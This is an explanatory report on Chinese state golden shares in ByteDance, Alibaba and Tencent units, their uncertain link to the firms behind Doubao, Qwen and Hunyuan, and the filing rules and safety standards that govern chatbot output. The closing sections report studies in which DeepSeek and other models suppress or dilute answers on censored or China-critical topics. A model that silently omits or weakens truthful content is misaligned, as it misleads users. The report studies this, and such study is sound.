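# What state golden shares mean for control of Chinese AI developers

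## What is a golden share, and what does it let the Chinese state do?

A golden share is a small stake in a company that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. The term dates from the 1980s, when the British government sold off state companies and kept shares that let it block certain decisions, typically a takeover. Other governments have copied the device, including the United States, which took a golden share in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. Caixin's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) describes a wider move by governments to keep lasting influence over companies after cross-border mergers.

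China's official term for a golden share is "special management share". It is usually a 1% stake sold by a private internet company. State bodies hold such stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, the groups that build the AI models Doubao, Qwen and Hunyuan. But officials designed the shares for news and video, and nearly all the evidence about how the shares work comes from those sectors.

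A British-style golden share matters mostly when someone tries to buy the company, whereas the Chinese version mainly gives the state influence over management. In 2016 Global Voices, a citizen-media network, listed the powers that came with a stake of just 1%: screening content before release and a say in investments, partnerships and appointments to the top business and content jobs. How many of these powers the state actually gets depends on the terms of each deal and on which company in the group sells the share.

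### A holding company abroad, operating companies in China

SoftBank's Vision Fund, Sequoia and KKR have all invested in ByteDance. According to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*, they own part of an offshore company that receives profits from the Chinese units. This holding company, ByteDance Ltd., is in the Cayman Islands. The operating companies below it, in mainland China, hold licences, employ staff and run products. None of the three investors owns a share in the company that holds the licences for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok.

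Chinese groups use this structure because the law bars foreigners from certain businesses. Kuaishou, a short-video company and ByteDance's main rival, said in its prospectus that foreigners may not hold equity in any enterprise that produces radio or television programmes. So the group puts the restricted business into a company whose registered owners are Chinese, called a variable interest entity, and ties it to the holding company by contract. Shen reported in *Beijing broadcaster's 1 per cent stake in short video app Kuaishou* that the registered owner of 99% of Kuaishou's main Beijing unit is another Chinese firm, and that a Kuaishou co-founder owns 90% of that firm.

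The golden shares are at the lower level of the corporate structure. *ByteDance releases first public update to corporate structure since 2020* (Oreskovic, 2023) describes a chart that ByteDance posted in March 2023. It shows unnamed "China State-Owned Enterprises" owning 1% of a Beijing company, which is connected by contractual agreements to the Cayman parent, ByteDance Ltd. A US House committee preparing to question TikTok's chief executive that month treated the two companies as interchangeable, and ByteDance correctly objected that the Beijing company had never been the parent. The 1% stake therefore carries votes in the Beijing company but no seat on the Cayman parent's board.

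### From the 2013 plenum to the 2017 news rules

The policy goes back to a decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee at its plenum in November 2013. The target then was national media organisations. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024) interprets the plan as a way for media companies to take in private money and grow without the state losing its hold on them. (Sayari sells ownership data, and its report is most useful as a pointer to the corporate records it cites.)

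In 2016 officials turned to private platforms. A draft proposal that circulated in the industry that spring would give the state 1% of a company and representation on its board. On 18 May the media regulator, then called the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio, Film and Television, met the big video sites, including Youku Tudou and Tencent's video service. It urged them to sign initial agreements with state media groups "voluntarily" by 10 June. Global Voices put the stakes at 1 to 10%. According to a Financial Times report that The Irish Times carried in January 2023, the regulator advised the state groups to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

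The state could already order websites to delete material after publication, but the authorities thought too much slipped through. Newspapers and broadcasters had propaganda officials in the building who read material before it went out. Golden shares were meant to give the state a seat inside internet companies so that it could also control what appeared on websites before publication.

The companies were reluctant, and some expected the plan to fail, partly because of the price. In 2017, 1% of Tencent's listed parent would have cost more than $4 billion, and its shareholders might have sued. Fox Business' *Beijing Pushes for a Direct Hand in China's Big Tech Firms*, a Dow Jones report from October 2017, shows that the first deals therefore went to small firms. The website of the People's Daily, the party newspaper, agreed to pay 7.2 million yuan for 1.5% of Tiexue, a nationalist military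 forum. The deal gave the newspaper's website a board seat and the job of reviewing everything on the forum, and Tiexue would pay for the reviews. At the news app Yidian Zixun, state investors paid 70 million yuan for 1%, and an official from the Beijing internet regulator moved into the office with a veto over editorial decisions.

One of the investors in Yidian Zixun was a new fund, the China Internet Investment Fund. The finance ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, set it up in 2017 with an initial 30 billion yuan. The fund also makes ordinary investments, so its name on a shareholder register doesn't prove that it holds a golden share. BusinessLive's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance*, a Bloomberg report from 2021, lists a truck-hailing app and the AI company SenseTime among the fund's holdings.

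The legal basis came in May 2017, when the CAC issued new rules on internet news. Article 6, which sets the conditions for a news licence, provides that news providers "meeting conditions shall be subject to a special management share system" and leaves the implementing rules to the CAC (*Internet News Information Service Management Regulations*, 2017, translation at DigiChina).

The regulations contain nothing else on golden shares. Article 6 applies only to internet news providers "meeting conditions", which it does not define, so Sayari is wrong to say that the CAC ordered all of them to adopt the system. "News" covers reporting and comment on politics, the economy, military matters, foreign affairs and sudden incidents. A company needs a licence to gather such news, reprint it or give others a platform for it, including on microblogs, messaging tools and live streams. A large social media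 company will struggle to stay outside these rules, but an AI laboratory with no news service is not covered and has no duty under Article 6 to give the state a share.

Licences give the state its bargaining power. Yidian Zixun took state money to secure licences for video, and a person close to the Tiexue deal expected the deal to help with "all kinds of licenses". Private platforms similarly conceded some decision-making powers to get streams of news data they needed for their business, according to the media scholar Angela Xiao Wu's summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *Golden shares in Chinese platforms* (2025).

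### What 2 million yuan bought at ByteDance

The best-documented golden share is in Beijing ByteDance Technology, the operating company that holds licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. On 30 April 2021 it sold a 1% stake to WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology, a state investment vehicle. A subsidiary of the China Internet Investment Fund owns 40% of that vehicle, and a Beijing city fund and a company under the state broadcaster CCTV own 30% each, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that ByteDance had negotiated for the state to buy into the operating company rather than the holding company. ByteDance renamed the operating company Beijing Douyin Information Service in 2022.

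The state paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000, for its 1% stake. This was face value, since the company raised its registered capital from 10 million to 200 million yuan in the same transaction. The price valued the whole company at $31 million, including the licences for an app with more than 600 million users. The stake was less of a bargain than this suggests, because the profits go to the holding company, but the state clearly wasn't buying it for the dividends.

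The motive for the stake is in some doubt. Sayari repeats press reports that the CAC wanted control over TikTok's algorithm after the Trump administration tried to force a sale of the app's US business in 2020. But The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* cites a Reuters report that the parties agreed on the stake in late 2019 and only registered it in 2021. If so, the attempt to force a sale cannot have been the original reason, and the news licences are the more likely reason.

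The company's charter, which the Financial Times obtained and described in the report carried by The Irish Times, sets out what the state got for its money. The vehicle may nominate one of the three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Some of the powers the charter gives that director are much stronger than others.

Wu had one of three votes on business matters, including strategy and investment plans, mergers and acquisitions, the allocation of profits, and the choice and pay of the three top executives. Under the bylaws, however, "appointing or dismissing the editor in chief requires approval" from the state's director. The editor in chief of a Chinese internet platform is responsible for content review and is in effect the chief censor. Wu could also chair the company's "content safety committee" or name somebody else to chair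 it. The Financial Times did not report what the committee may decide, so it is unclear how much power this adds.

Suppose management wants the Beijing company to spend 5 billion yuan on data centres. Wu, the state's director, votes against the plan, but it passes because the other two directors vote in favour. The Financial Times wrote that the other directors can outvote Wu on "some issues" but didn't list them, so this example assumes they include investment plans. Despite losing the vote, Wu has seen the plan and heard the argument for it, and can call another board meeting at will.

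If the same two directors wanted a new editor in chief who was more relaxed about what people post on Douyin, they could win the vote two to one again, but the state's director could still block the appointment by withholding approval. They also couldn't dismiss the current editor without that director's approval.

The quoted clause lets the state's director block a candidate for editor in chief, but not install one whom the other two directors refuse to put forward. The Financial Times also wrote that Wu had the right to appoint the editor in chief, which goes further than the sentence it quoted from the bylaws. Still, the company has more to lose in a standoff, because Article 11 of the 2017 rules requires every news provider to have an editor in chief. A provider that persists in doing without one faces a fine of up to 30,000 yuan and, much worse, a halt to its news updates. The same article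 requires providers only to file the editor's name with the internet authorities, whereas the bylaws require the state's director to consent beforehand.

Some scholars say the shares give the state more power than this. Angela Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the stakes in ByteDance and Sina, the company behind the microblog Weibo, had let the government "exercise veto rights over important corporate decisions". ByteDance's reported charter terms support this claim if choosing the editor in chief counts as an important corporate decision. On mergers or investments, the reported terms give the state a say and a vote, but a veto would require a further clause that nobody has published.

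The state's director may also have more influence than a count of board votes suggests. A news licence lasts three years, so a board that outvotes the regulator's nominee may soon need the regulator to renew the company's licence. But that pressure comes from the licence and would exist even if the state held no shares. Jeffrey Towson, a former Peking University professor, told Nikkei Asia when the deal became public that control over Chinese media "does not require ownership".

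The arrangement was still in place in 2026. A firm backed by the internet regulator holds 1% of Douyin Information Service and has a board seat, according to US legislative news service Legis1's summary of a report written for Congress that year. The summary does not name the director. Wu Shugang was the appointee in 2021, and Sayari still listed Wu as a director in February 2024, but there is no public record of whether Wu holds the seat now.

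### Kuaishou's denial, and the unpublished terms elsewhere

Kuaishou disputes that its golden share works like ByteDance's. On 26 October 2022 Beijing Radio and Television Station, a broadcaster under the city government, registered a 1% stake in Beijing Kuaishou Technology, for which it paid 1.01 million yuan. Shi Yesen, a former executive of one of the broadcaster's subsidiaries, joined the board the same day. When talk spread that the broadcaster could veto business decisions, Kuaishou called it an untrue online rumour, as Yang and Goh reported in *China's Kuaishou says state broadcaster has no veto rights over business*. The company added that the stake was in one Chinese unit and did not affect the parent, and that the unit was cooperating with the broadcaster on content.

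Kuaishou's denial may well be accurate, because it covered only business decisions, and ByteDance's charter gives the state no known veto over those either. Kuaishou did not say who approves its editor in chief. But as a listed company it has a strong reason to reassure its shareholders, and it did not publish the charter that would settle the matter.

The broadcaster holds Kuaishou's golden share, the 2022 stake in its Beijing operating company that came with a board seat. Some accounts name the China Internet Investment Fund as the holder, but they confuse this stake with the fund's earlier one. The fund bought about 1% of Kuaishou's Cayman holding company in 2018, according to the prospectus.

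State vehicles hold 1% stakes in operating companies of both Alibaba and Tencent. The terms are unpublished, and there is no leaked charter or denial. The media regulator's 2016 advice suggests what the state probably asked for, but it is not evidence of what the two companies agreed to.

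## Do the shares reach the companies that build Doubao, Qwen and Hunyuan?

The state's golden share may reach the company that builds Doubao at ByteDance, but the evidence for Alibaba and Tencent is too thin to tell. Each group consists of dozens of companies, and a golden share gives the state formal rights in only one of them. To check whether those rights extend to an AI model, one needs to know which company the state holds its share in, which company completed the CAC's model filing (a procedure, with a safety assessment, that comes before a public launch), and which company runs the chatbot. If the first company is the same as either of the others, the state's director sits on the board of a company that answers to the regulator for the model or the chatbot.

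In the table, entries marked "documented" are based on a business record or the company's own legal terms, and those marked "reported" are based on a press, government or research account.

| Product | Company with the state's share | Company that filed the model | Company that runs the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance: Doubao | Beijing Douyin Information Service (documented) | Skylark, the first model: a "Douyin" company (reported), exact name unknown. Doubao: unknown | Unknown. Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology runs the Doubao team's website (documented) |
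| Alibaba: Qwen | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology (documented); Youku Film and Television (reported) | Unknown | Shanghai Zhixin Puhui Technology, as of March 2025 (documented) |
| Alibaba: Quark | The same two companies | Unknown, probably a Guangdong company | Guangzhou Dongyue Information Technology (documented) |
| Tencent: Hunyuan and the Yuanbao chatbot | Shenzhen Yayue Technology (reported) | Unknown | Unknown |

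The gaps are mostly in the filing column. The CAC publishes a list of filed models that, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024), includes the filing entity, but secondary accounts tend to name only the group, which leaves many possible filers. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted algorithm and model filings up to April 2025 and linked 66 to Alibaba and its affiliate Ant, 52 to Tencent and 20 to ByteDance. Alibaba's came from units including its logistics arm, shopping site, office app, research institute and food delivery service.

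### ByteDance and the Skylark filing

ByteDance had a model in the first batch of 11 that China approved under the 2023 generative AI rules, according to Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations*. The model was Skylark (云雀), the forerunner of Doubao. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies with these filings, lists Skylark under "ByteDance / the Doubao ecosystem", which does not identify the legal entity that filed it.

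Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) offers a better clue. It describes a Mercedes-Benz voice assistant that uses "Douyin's Skylark", and the city government ought to know whose model this is because Beijing's authorities recommend local models for national approval. The golden-share company is Beijing Douyin Information Service, so it is the company most likely to have filed Skylark. This isn't proof, since a press release could use "Douyin" for any of several ByteDance companies.

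If the golden-share company did file Skylark, the state's director would have their existing powers inside the company that answers to the CAC for the model, though the filing would add no new ones. ByteDance could not then dismiss the golden share as relevant only to its video business.

ByteDance's *Privacy Policy* (2024) links Doubao to a different company, defining the "Doubao Team" as Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology and its subsidiaries and affiliates. The policy applies to the team's website and any other service that links to the policy, so it may not cover the chatbot. The state is not known to hold a golden share in Chuntian Zhiyun.

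### Alibaba's two stakes

Both of Alibaba's golden shares are in its entertainment and browsing businesses. On 4 January 2023 a vehicle of the China Internet Investment Fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology (Sayari translates the name as Guangzhou Antler). Two people involved told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at Youku, Alibaba's video site, and UCWeb, its mobile browser. Guangzhou Lujiao also appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official.

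The second stake belongs to an investment vehicle of Zhejiang Media Group, a state-owned provincial company. The vehicle took 1% of Youku Film and Television, a Shanghai company, and put one of the group's executives, Jin Jun, on the board, according to Asia Fund Managers' *China takes ‘golden shares’ in Alibaba; Tencent next*.

Neither company appears in the terms for Alibaba's main chatbot. Alibaba's *通义用户服务协议* (2025), the user agreement for Tongyi, names Shanghai Zhixin Puhui Technology as the operator and Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name for Qwen, as the model the service relies on. The agreement took effect on 28 March 2025 and allows for a change of operator, so the operator may have changed since. The software company JetBrains lists Alibaba Cloud Computing as the provider of Qwen-Max for its AI tools in China. That makes Alibaba Cloud Computing a reasonable guess for who filed Qwen,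 though it could be supplying a model that an affiliate filed.

Quark, Alibaba's search app and AI assistant, is a more promising place to look for a link. Guangzhou Dongyue Information Technology operates Quark, according to Alibaba's *夸克智能服务协议*, the service agreement for Quark's AI features. Quark also has its own model filing, numbered Guangdong-quarkman-20231116 in Alibaba's *夸克智能服务算法及模型备案公示说明*, a public notice about Quark's algorithms. The prefix suggests that a Guangdong company filed the model, because companies apply through the internet regulator's office in their own province, according to the Guangzhou Municipal Government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

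Guangzhou Dongyue and Guangzhou Lujiao, the company with the golden share, are both in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong. If Dongyue belongs to Lujiao or to UCWeb, a director with apparent ties to the CAC sits above an AI assistant with its own filed model, which would be a clearer link than any documented at ByteDance. But Dongyue's ownership is unconfirmed, and a shared city is weak evidence when so many technology companies are based there. The link would also be to Quark's own model, not to Qwen.

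### Tencent's late and poorly documented share

Tencent was still negotiating over the share in January 2023. A person close to the group told the Financial Times that Tencent wanted a government body from Shenzhen, its home city, to take the share instead of the Beijing-based fund that had invested in units of Alibaba, ByteDance and Weibo. Bilibili, a video site, was pushing for a shareholder from Shanghai. Presumably the companies expected officials with an interest in the local economy to be easier to deal with.

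Tencent seems not to have got what it wanted. Sayari found that a Beijing vehicle, Online Investment Zhicheng, bought a golden share in Shenzhen Yayue Technology in mid-October 2023. The vehicle's legal representative, Yang Zhao, and its supervisor, Wang Yuan, also have ties to the vehicles behind other golden shares, and Sayari thinks both are probably CAC officials. However, the Reuters article Sayari cites for the purchase is from November 2022, almost a year before it happened, so the finding depends on Sayari's own reading of the corporate records.

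There is even less evidence on the AI side. Sabio lists a filed model named Tencent Hunyuan Assistant but doesn't name the legal entity that filed it, and the company that runs Yuanbao is unconfirmed. There is no basis for claiming or ruling out a link between Shenzhen Yayue and either product.

### Can influence cross from one company to another?

Formal rights apply only to the company that granted them, but executives, reviewers and licences can be shared across companies. The golden-share company holds Douyin's licences, while Douyin's App Store page, *抖音*, lists a different company, Beijing Microlive Vision Technology, as the publisher. The Financial Times nevertheless concluded from the bylaws that the state's director had power over content on Douyin. The director's power at ByteDance therefore already extends to an app that another company publishes, so the name of the company behind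 Doubao isn't enough to determine whether that power also covers Doubao.

The most likely route to Doubao is through the editor in chief, whose appointment the state has the right to approve. Sayari identifies Zhang Fuping as both editor in chief of ByteDance and secretary of its Party committee, the Communist Party's organisation inside the company. It is not known whether the editor's job covers what Doubao may answer. If it does, the state's approval right matters for Doubao too, whichever company runs it. The state acquired its rights in April 2021, more than two years before China approved any model under the generative AI rules, and the Financial Times did not report whether the editor or the "content safety committee" deals with AI products.

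A group might also share review teams between its video app and its chatbot, since both need content review. In one of Quark's assistants, a filter checks each question before it reaches the model and returns a stock answer if the question fails. The assistant then checks the model's reply too. A group that already employs people to decide what may appear on its video site could save money by having them review chatbot content as well. But this is a guess, because it is not publicly known who writes the filter rules at Quark, Doubao or Yuanbao.

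Licences could matter if chatbots start to count as news services. Sabio points out that a model filing does not authorise a company to run a business it has no licence for, and that news may need separate approval. If Doubao began to offer a daily digest of political news, ByteDance would need a news licence. The obvious company to provide it would be the one that already holds licences for Toutiao and has the state's director on its board. Alibaba seems keen to avoid the issue. Its notice about Quark tells users not to regard AI answers or search results as an internet news service, though the notice doesn't bind the CAC.

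Informal access is the hardest route to test. A director hears about plans at board meetings and gets to know managers who may work for other parts of the group. ByteDance was evidently worried about how this looked. Two people told the Financial Times that executives took "ByteDance" out of the Beijing company's name in 2022 to distance the group's global products from the state's director. Sayari suggests that the new name may have been meant to hide ByteDance's ties to the state.

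ByteDance replied that the unit had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". The denial is broad, since "visibility" would cover informal access as well as votes, but it only concerns operations outside China, which in 2023 meant TikTok above all. Doubao serves the Chinese public, so the Beijing company could still have a good deal of input into it even if ByteDance's statement is entirely true.

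### State money in the start-ups

The Chinese state has put money into several of the country's best-known AI start-ups without any reported golden share. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the owners of five leading independent developers as of 6 August 2026. WireScreen sells ownership data, and it calculated many of its figures by following each shareholder back to its ultimate owners.

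| Developer | Founders' position | State capital |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: 81.6% economic interest | 0.28%, through a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: 51.8% holding | 18.1%, across eighteen government bodies |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together: 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin: 99% on a register that predates an April 2026 conversion | Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026; size unknown |
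| MiniMax | Yan Junjie: 72.1% of votes at its January 2026 listing | No figure given |

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, has the largest figure and probably the least state influence per percentage point. Its Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders, and none of them is a government body. The state's 18.1% only appears when one looks at who invested in the funds that invested in Moonshot. The national pension fund accounts for 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau for 2.7%, and the rest trails off to a district office with 0.1%. (WireScreen records a further 4.5% for state enterprises and 3.6% for government guidance funds, but keeps these apart from the 18.1%.)

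Moonshot has probably taken public money. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital commitments that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). A Chinese start-up that raises a lot of money at home will usually get some of it from the state, whether or not any official is interested in its models.

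The 18.1% is also an economic interest, which is a poor measure of voting power. An economic interest is usually calculated by multiplying the percentages along the ownership chain. If a city owns half of a fund and the fund owns 10% of a start-up, the city's economic interest is 5%. But the fund manager normally casts the votes for the whole 10%, and the city may have no say in how. Eighteen government bodies with small interests in different funds are therefore not equivalent to a single shareholder with 18.1% of the votes.

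DeepSeek is the reverse case, with a tiny state stake that reportedly does carry a vote. On the reported terms of its June 2026 funding round, the commercial investors, including Tencent, the online retailer JD and the battery maker CATL, took units without votes and agreed not to sell for five years. The national AI fund's 0.28% is reportedly the only outside stake with voting rights. Those rights give the fund almost no power over decisions, because the round left Liang in control and 0.28% is too small to change the result of a vote. They are still notable because the state got a vote when Tencent could not. The fund may also get information or a hearing that other investors lack, but WireScreen reports no board seat or veto.

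The ByteDance stake carries special rights out of proportion to its size. The China Internet Investment Fund's economic interest in the Beijing company is only 0.4%, because its subsidiary owns 40% of the vehicle that holds the 1% stake. But that vehicle appoints a third of the board, and its director can block the appointment of an editor in chief. That veto matters more for control over content than the 0.4% an investor would care about.

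Ownership statistics often don't separate state shareholding from state control. Trivium China classed about 22% of the filings in its data as coming from state-affiliated entities, a category that includes companies in which a state fund holds equity alongside private owners. ByteDance's Beijing company fits that description, yet Trivium China counted ByteDance as private. Either label is defensible, but we can't tell from it who can block a decision.

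A share register also cannot rule out golden shares at the start-ups. Sayari notes that Chinese corporate records don't mark a stake as golden. The usual clues are a holding of about 1%, a state owner further up the ownership chain and a new director from a regulator or state media group. WireScreen reports no special rights at any of the five, but such rights would be in a charter or shareholder agreement, which are rarely public.

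If the state took golden shares in the start-ups, they could be stronger than the one at ByteDance, where the state has no seat on the board of the Cayman parent. Some of the start-ups are giving up their offshore parents under regulatory pressure. StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, Moonshot is reportedly considering the same, and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong as a company incorporated in China. When the parent company is Chinese, a director with special rights there would sit on the group's top board.

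## Which state powers shape what the models say?

A Chinese chatbot has to satisfy the state whether or not the state owns a share in its developer. Besides shares, the state has power over developers through Party committees, a government register of algorithms, and the 2023 rules on generative AI. The 2023 rules have the most influence on what a model says, because officials test the model before launch and can keep it off the market.

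### Party committees

China's Company Law provides for Party organisations in companies, including private ones, and requires companies to support their activities. The Party's constitution requires any workplace with three or more full Party members to form one. The Party committee decides major matters in a state-owned company, but its formal role in a private company is weaker. There it promotes Party policy and oversees whether the firm obeys the law, and it has no vote on the board.

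Much therefore depends on who is on the committee. Sayari found that ByteDance's Party secretary is also its editor in chief, so the editor answers to the Party as well. If the state sold its golden share, its director would lose the right to approve the editor, but anyone who held both jobs would still answer to the Party.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a Party committee changes in a private firm. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt, in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), studied a policy that told state-owned companies to write the Party's role into their charters. Some listed private companies did the same, although the policy did not cover them. This may reflect a wish to look loyal more than a change in who makes decisions. No Party committee is known to have decided how an AI model should answer, though such a decision would be unlikely to become public.

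### Algorithm filing

Algorithm filing requires companies to enter their algorithms in the CAC's register. It began in March 2022 with the algorithms behind news feeds, short-video apps and search rankings. Han Kun Law Offices' overview of China's AI rules, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), explains that the CAC extended the requirement to AI-generated text, sound and images in January 2023.

The duty covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) advised clients to read this phrase broadly, since any service open to the general public may qualify. A public chatbot almost certainly does. Both the company that supplies the underlying model and the company that runs the app have to file.

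A company first registers itself and then the algorithm. It submits a self-assessment and a statement of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm safety. Together, these describe its organisation, internal rules and safety measures. It also drafts a public notice explaining how the algorithm works and what it is for. The CAC legally has 30 working days to complete its review, but in 2023 Han Kun estimated that companies usually waited two to three months because they often had to supply more documents.

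The filing requirement is a fairly weak control on what a chatbot says. The company writes the assessment itself, and the 2022 rules allow it to file up to ten working days after the service starts.

### The 2023 rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "socialist core values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the national image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or contains violence, pornography or "false and harmful information". The article also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy, so its scope is wider than censorship.

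These duties affect training as well as the finished service. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, report it and fix the problem through measures such as further training. Article 19 lets inspectors demand an explanation of the training data, the labelling rules and the algorithm, and any technical help they need. The state's director at ByteDance has no reported right of this kind over any model.

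Article 17 requires a safety assessment and an algorithm filing from services that can influence public opinion. In practice, companies must also complete a separate model filing, which is the main obstacle. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, a guide supported by a Beijing law society, explains that companies do the algorithm filing online with the CAC but submit the model filing on paper through the CAC's provincial office.

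Penalties come mainly from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, Article 21 allows officials to issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Suspension would hurt the provider of a large chatbot far more than most fines.

Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it internally or sell it only abroad without meeting these requirements. However, Han Kun warned that a supplier to businesses may still be covered if its customers offer the model to the public, for example in a customer-service bot, and that a large enough beta test may count as a public launch.

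### One chatbot's route to launch

According to the Guangzhou Municipal Government's guide, a company in Guangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to launch a chatbot starts by getting an application form from the internet regulator's office in Guangdong province. It then compiles a file on the model, including the training data, the labelling rules, the keywords it blocks, the questions it used for testing and a safety assessment report.

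The benchmark for that report is a national standard in force since November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, and the rest range from copyright infringement to unreliable medical information.

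The company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and people check the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk, so a model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. An automated check has the same pass mark. The standard applies this test to the model's raw output, before any filter, so a company can't pass by filtering a model that readily produces banned content.

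A separate test covers refusals. It uses two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The company tries at least 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

The questions a model ought to answer must include some about China's system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that avoided every sensitive subject would fail. The developer has to train the model to give acceptable answers about China, which are harder for users to notice than refusals.

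The standard also covers training data. A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy" information, and must filter all other data before training. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese developers compete and how fast they update their models. Some developers helped draft the standard, including Alibaba Cloud Computing, DeepSeek and Guangzhou Dongyue, which operates Quark.

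Once the report is ready, the Guangzhou company sends the file to the provincial office with two kinds of test account, one with the company's extra moderation switched on and one without, so that officials can see what the model does on its own. Officials check the documents and run their own safety tests. If the model fails, the company adjusts it or corrects the paperwork and applies again. If it passes, the CAC repeats both reviews at national level. The CAC issues a filing number if the model passes again, but if it fails, the company has to start over.

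The chatbot can now launch, displaying the model's name and filing number. The company is supposed to update its blocked keywords every week and its test questions every month, and to repeat its safety assessment after any important update. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register with the local office and doesn't need a safety assessment report.

Many companies complete the process. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the model filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local governments even pay companies for passing. Hangzhou, where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based, offers up to 500,000 yuan towards the cost of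 testing a model.

The authorities also act against products already on the market. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July 2026. "Dealt with" could mean anything from a warning to removal, so the figure is better evidence of activity than of severity. In a clearer case, an app store operator removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023 and told developers that they lacked the necessary permits.

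### How the golden share compares

| Power | Firms covered | Stage it reaches | Sanction | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden share | Particular companies in a few large groups | Board decisions and, at ByteDance, the choice of editor in chief | The state's director withholds approval | Directors appointed; no known use on a model |
| Party committee | Companies with at least three Party members | No defined stage; works through people | Party discipline for members | Shared post at ByteDance; no known use on a model |
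| Algorithm filing | Services that can influence public opinion | Description of the algorithm, around launch | Warning, correction order, suspension | Public lists of filed algorithms |
| Interim Measures and model filing | Generative AI services for the mainland public; filing if they can influence public opinion | Training data, raw output, filters and the running service | Warning, correction order, suspension; penalties under other laws | 1,245 services filed; campaign against 14,000 products |

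Of the four powers compared here, the golden share is the narrowest and has the least certain link to the models. Officials wanted it for control before publication, a need that hardly exists for chatbots because model filing already lets officials examine them before anyone can use them.

The golden share does have one advantage over filing, because a director or an editor in chief is at the company all year, while filing officials see a sample of answers on a particular day. If a scandal breaks after the test, the questions won't have covered it, and somebody at the company has to decide by the next morning what the chatbot may say about it.

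### Do models without a golden share censor less?

If golden shares were the main cause of censorship, a model from a company without one should answer more freely. DeepSeek in early 2025 is a good test, because a national AI fund didn't take its 0.28% stake in the company until more than a year later.

That February and March, for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. They asked in Chinese through DeepSeek's API, the interface for outside software. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare its reasoning with its answers.

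Outright refusals were rare. Twelve topics produced an error message or a blank. In another 72 cases, 11% of the total, the reasoning dealt with the topic but the answer contained none of the keywords from the question. Neither happened with 20 harmless topics used as a baseline. Questions about the legal system, politics and history were affected most, while those on technology and the environment were not affected.

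The keyword measure is crude because it counts an answer that paraphrases the topic as suppression, but not one that names the topic and then recites the official position. But the error messages don't depend on keywords, and DeepSeek had no reported state shareholder at the time, so a golden share is not necessary for censorship.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, found a larger effect. It asked models to write social media posts in English promoting specific claims. Fifty claims were harmless, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. Another fifty were factually grounded but critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Each claim came in four differently worded requests, and another AI model judged whether the post made the claim without weakening it.

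| Model | Harmless claims | China-critical claims | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |

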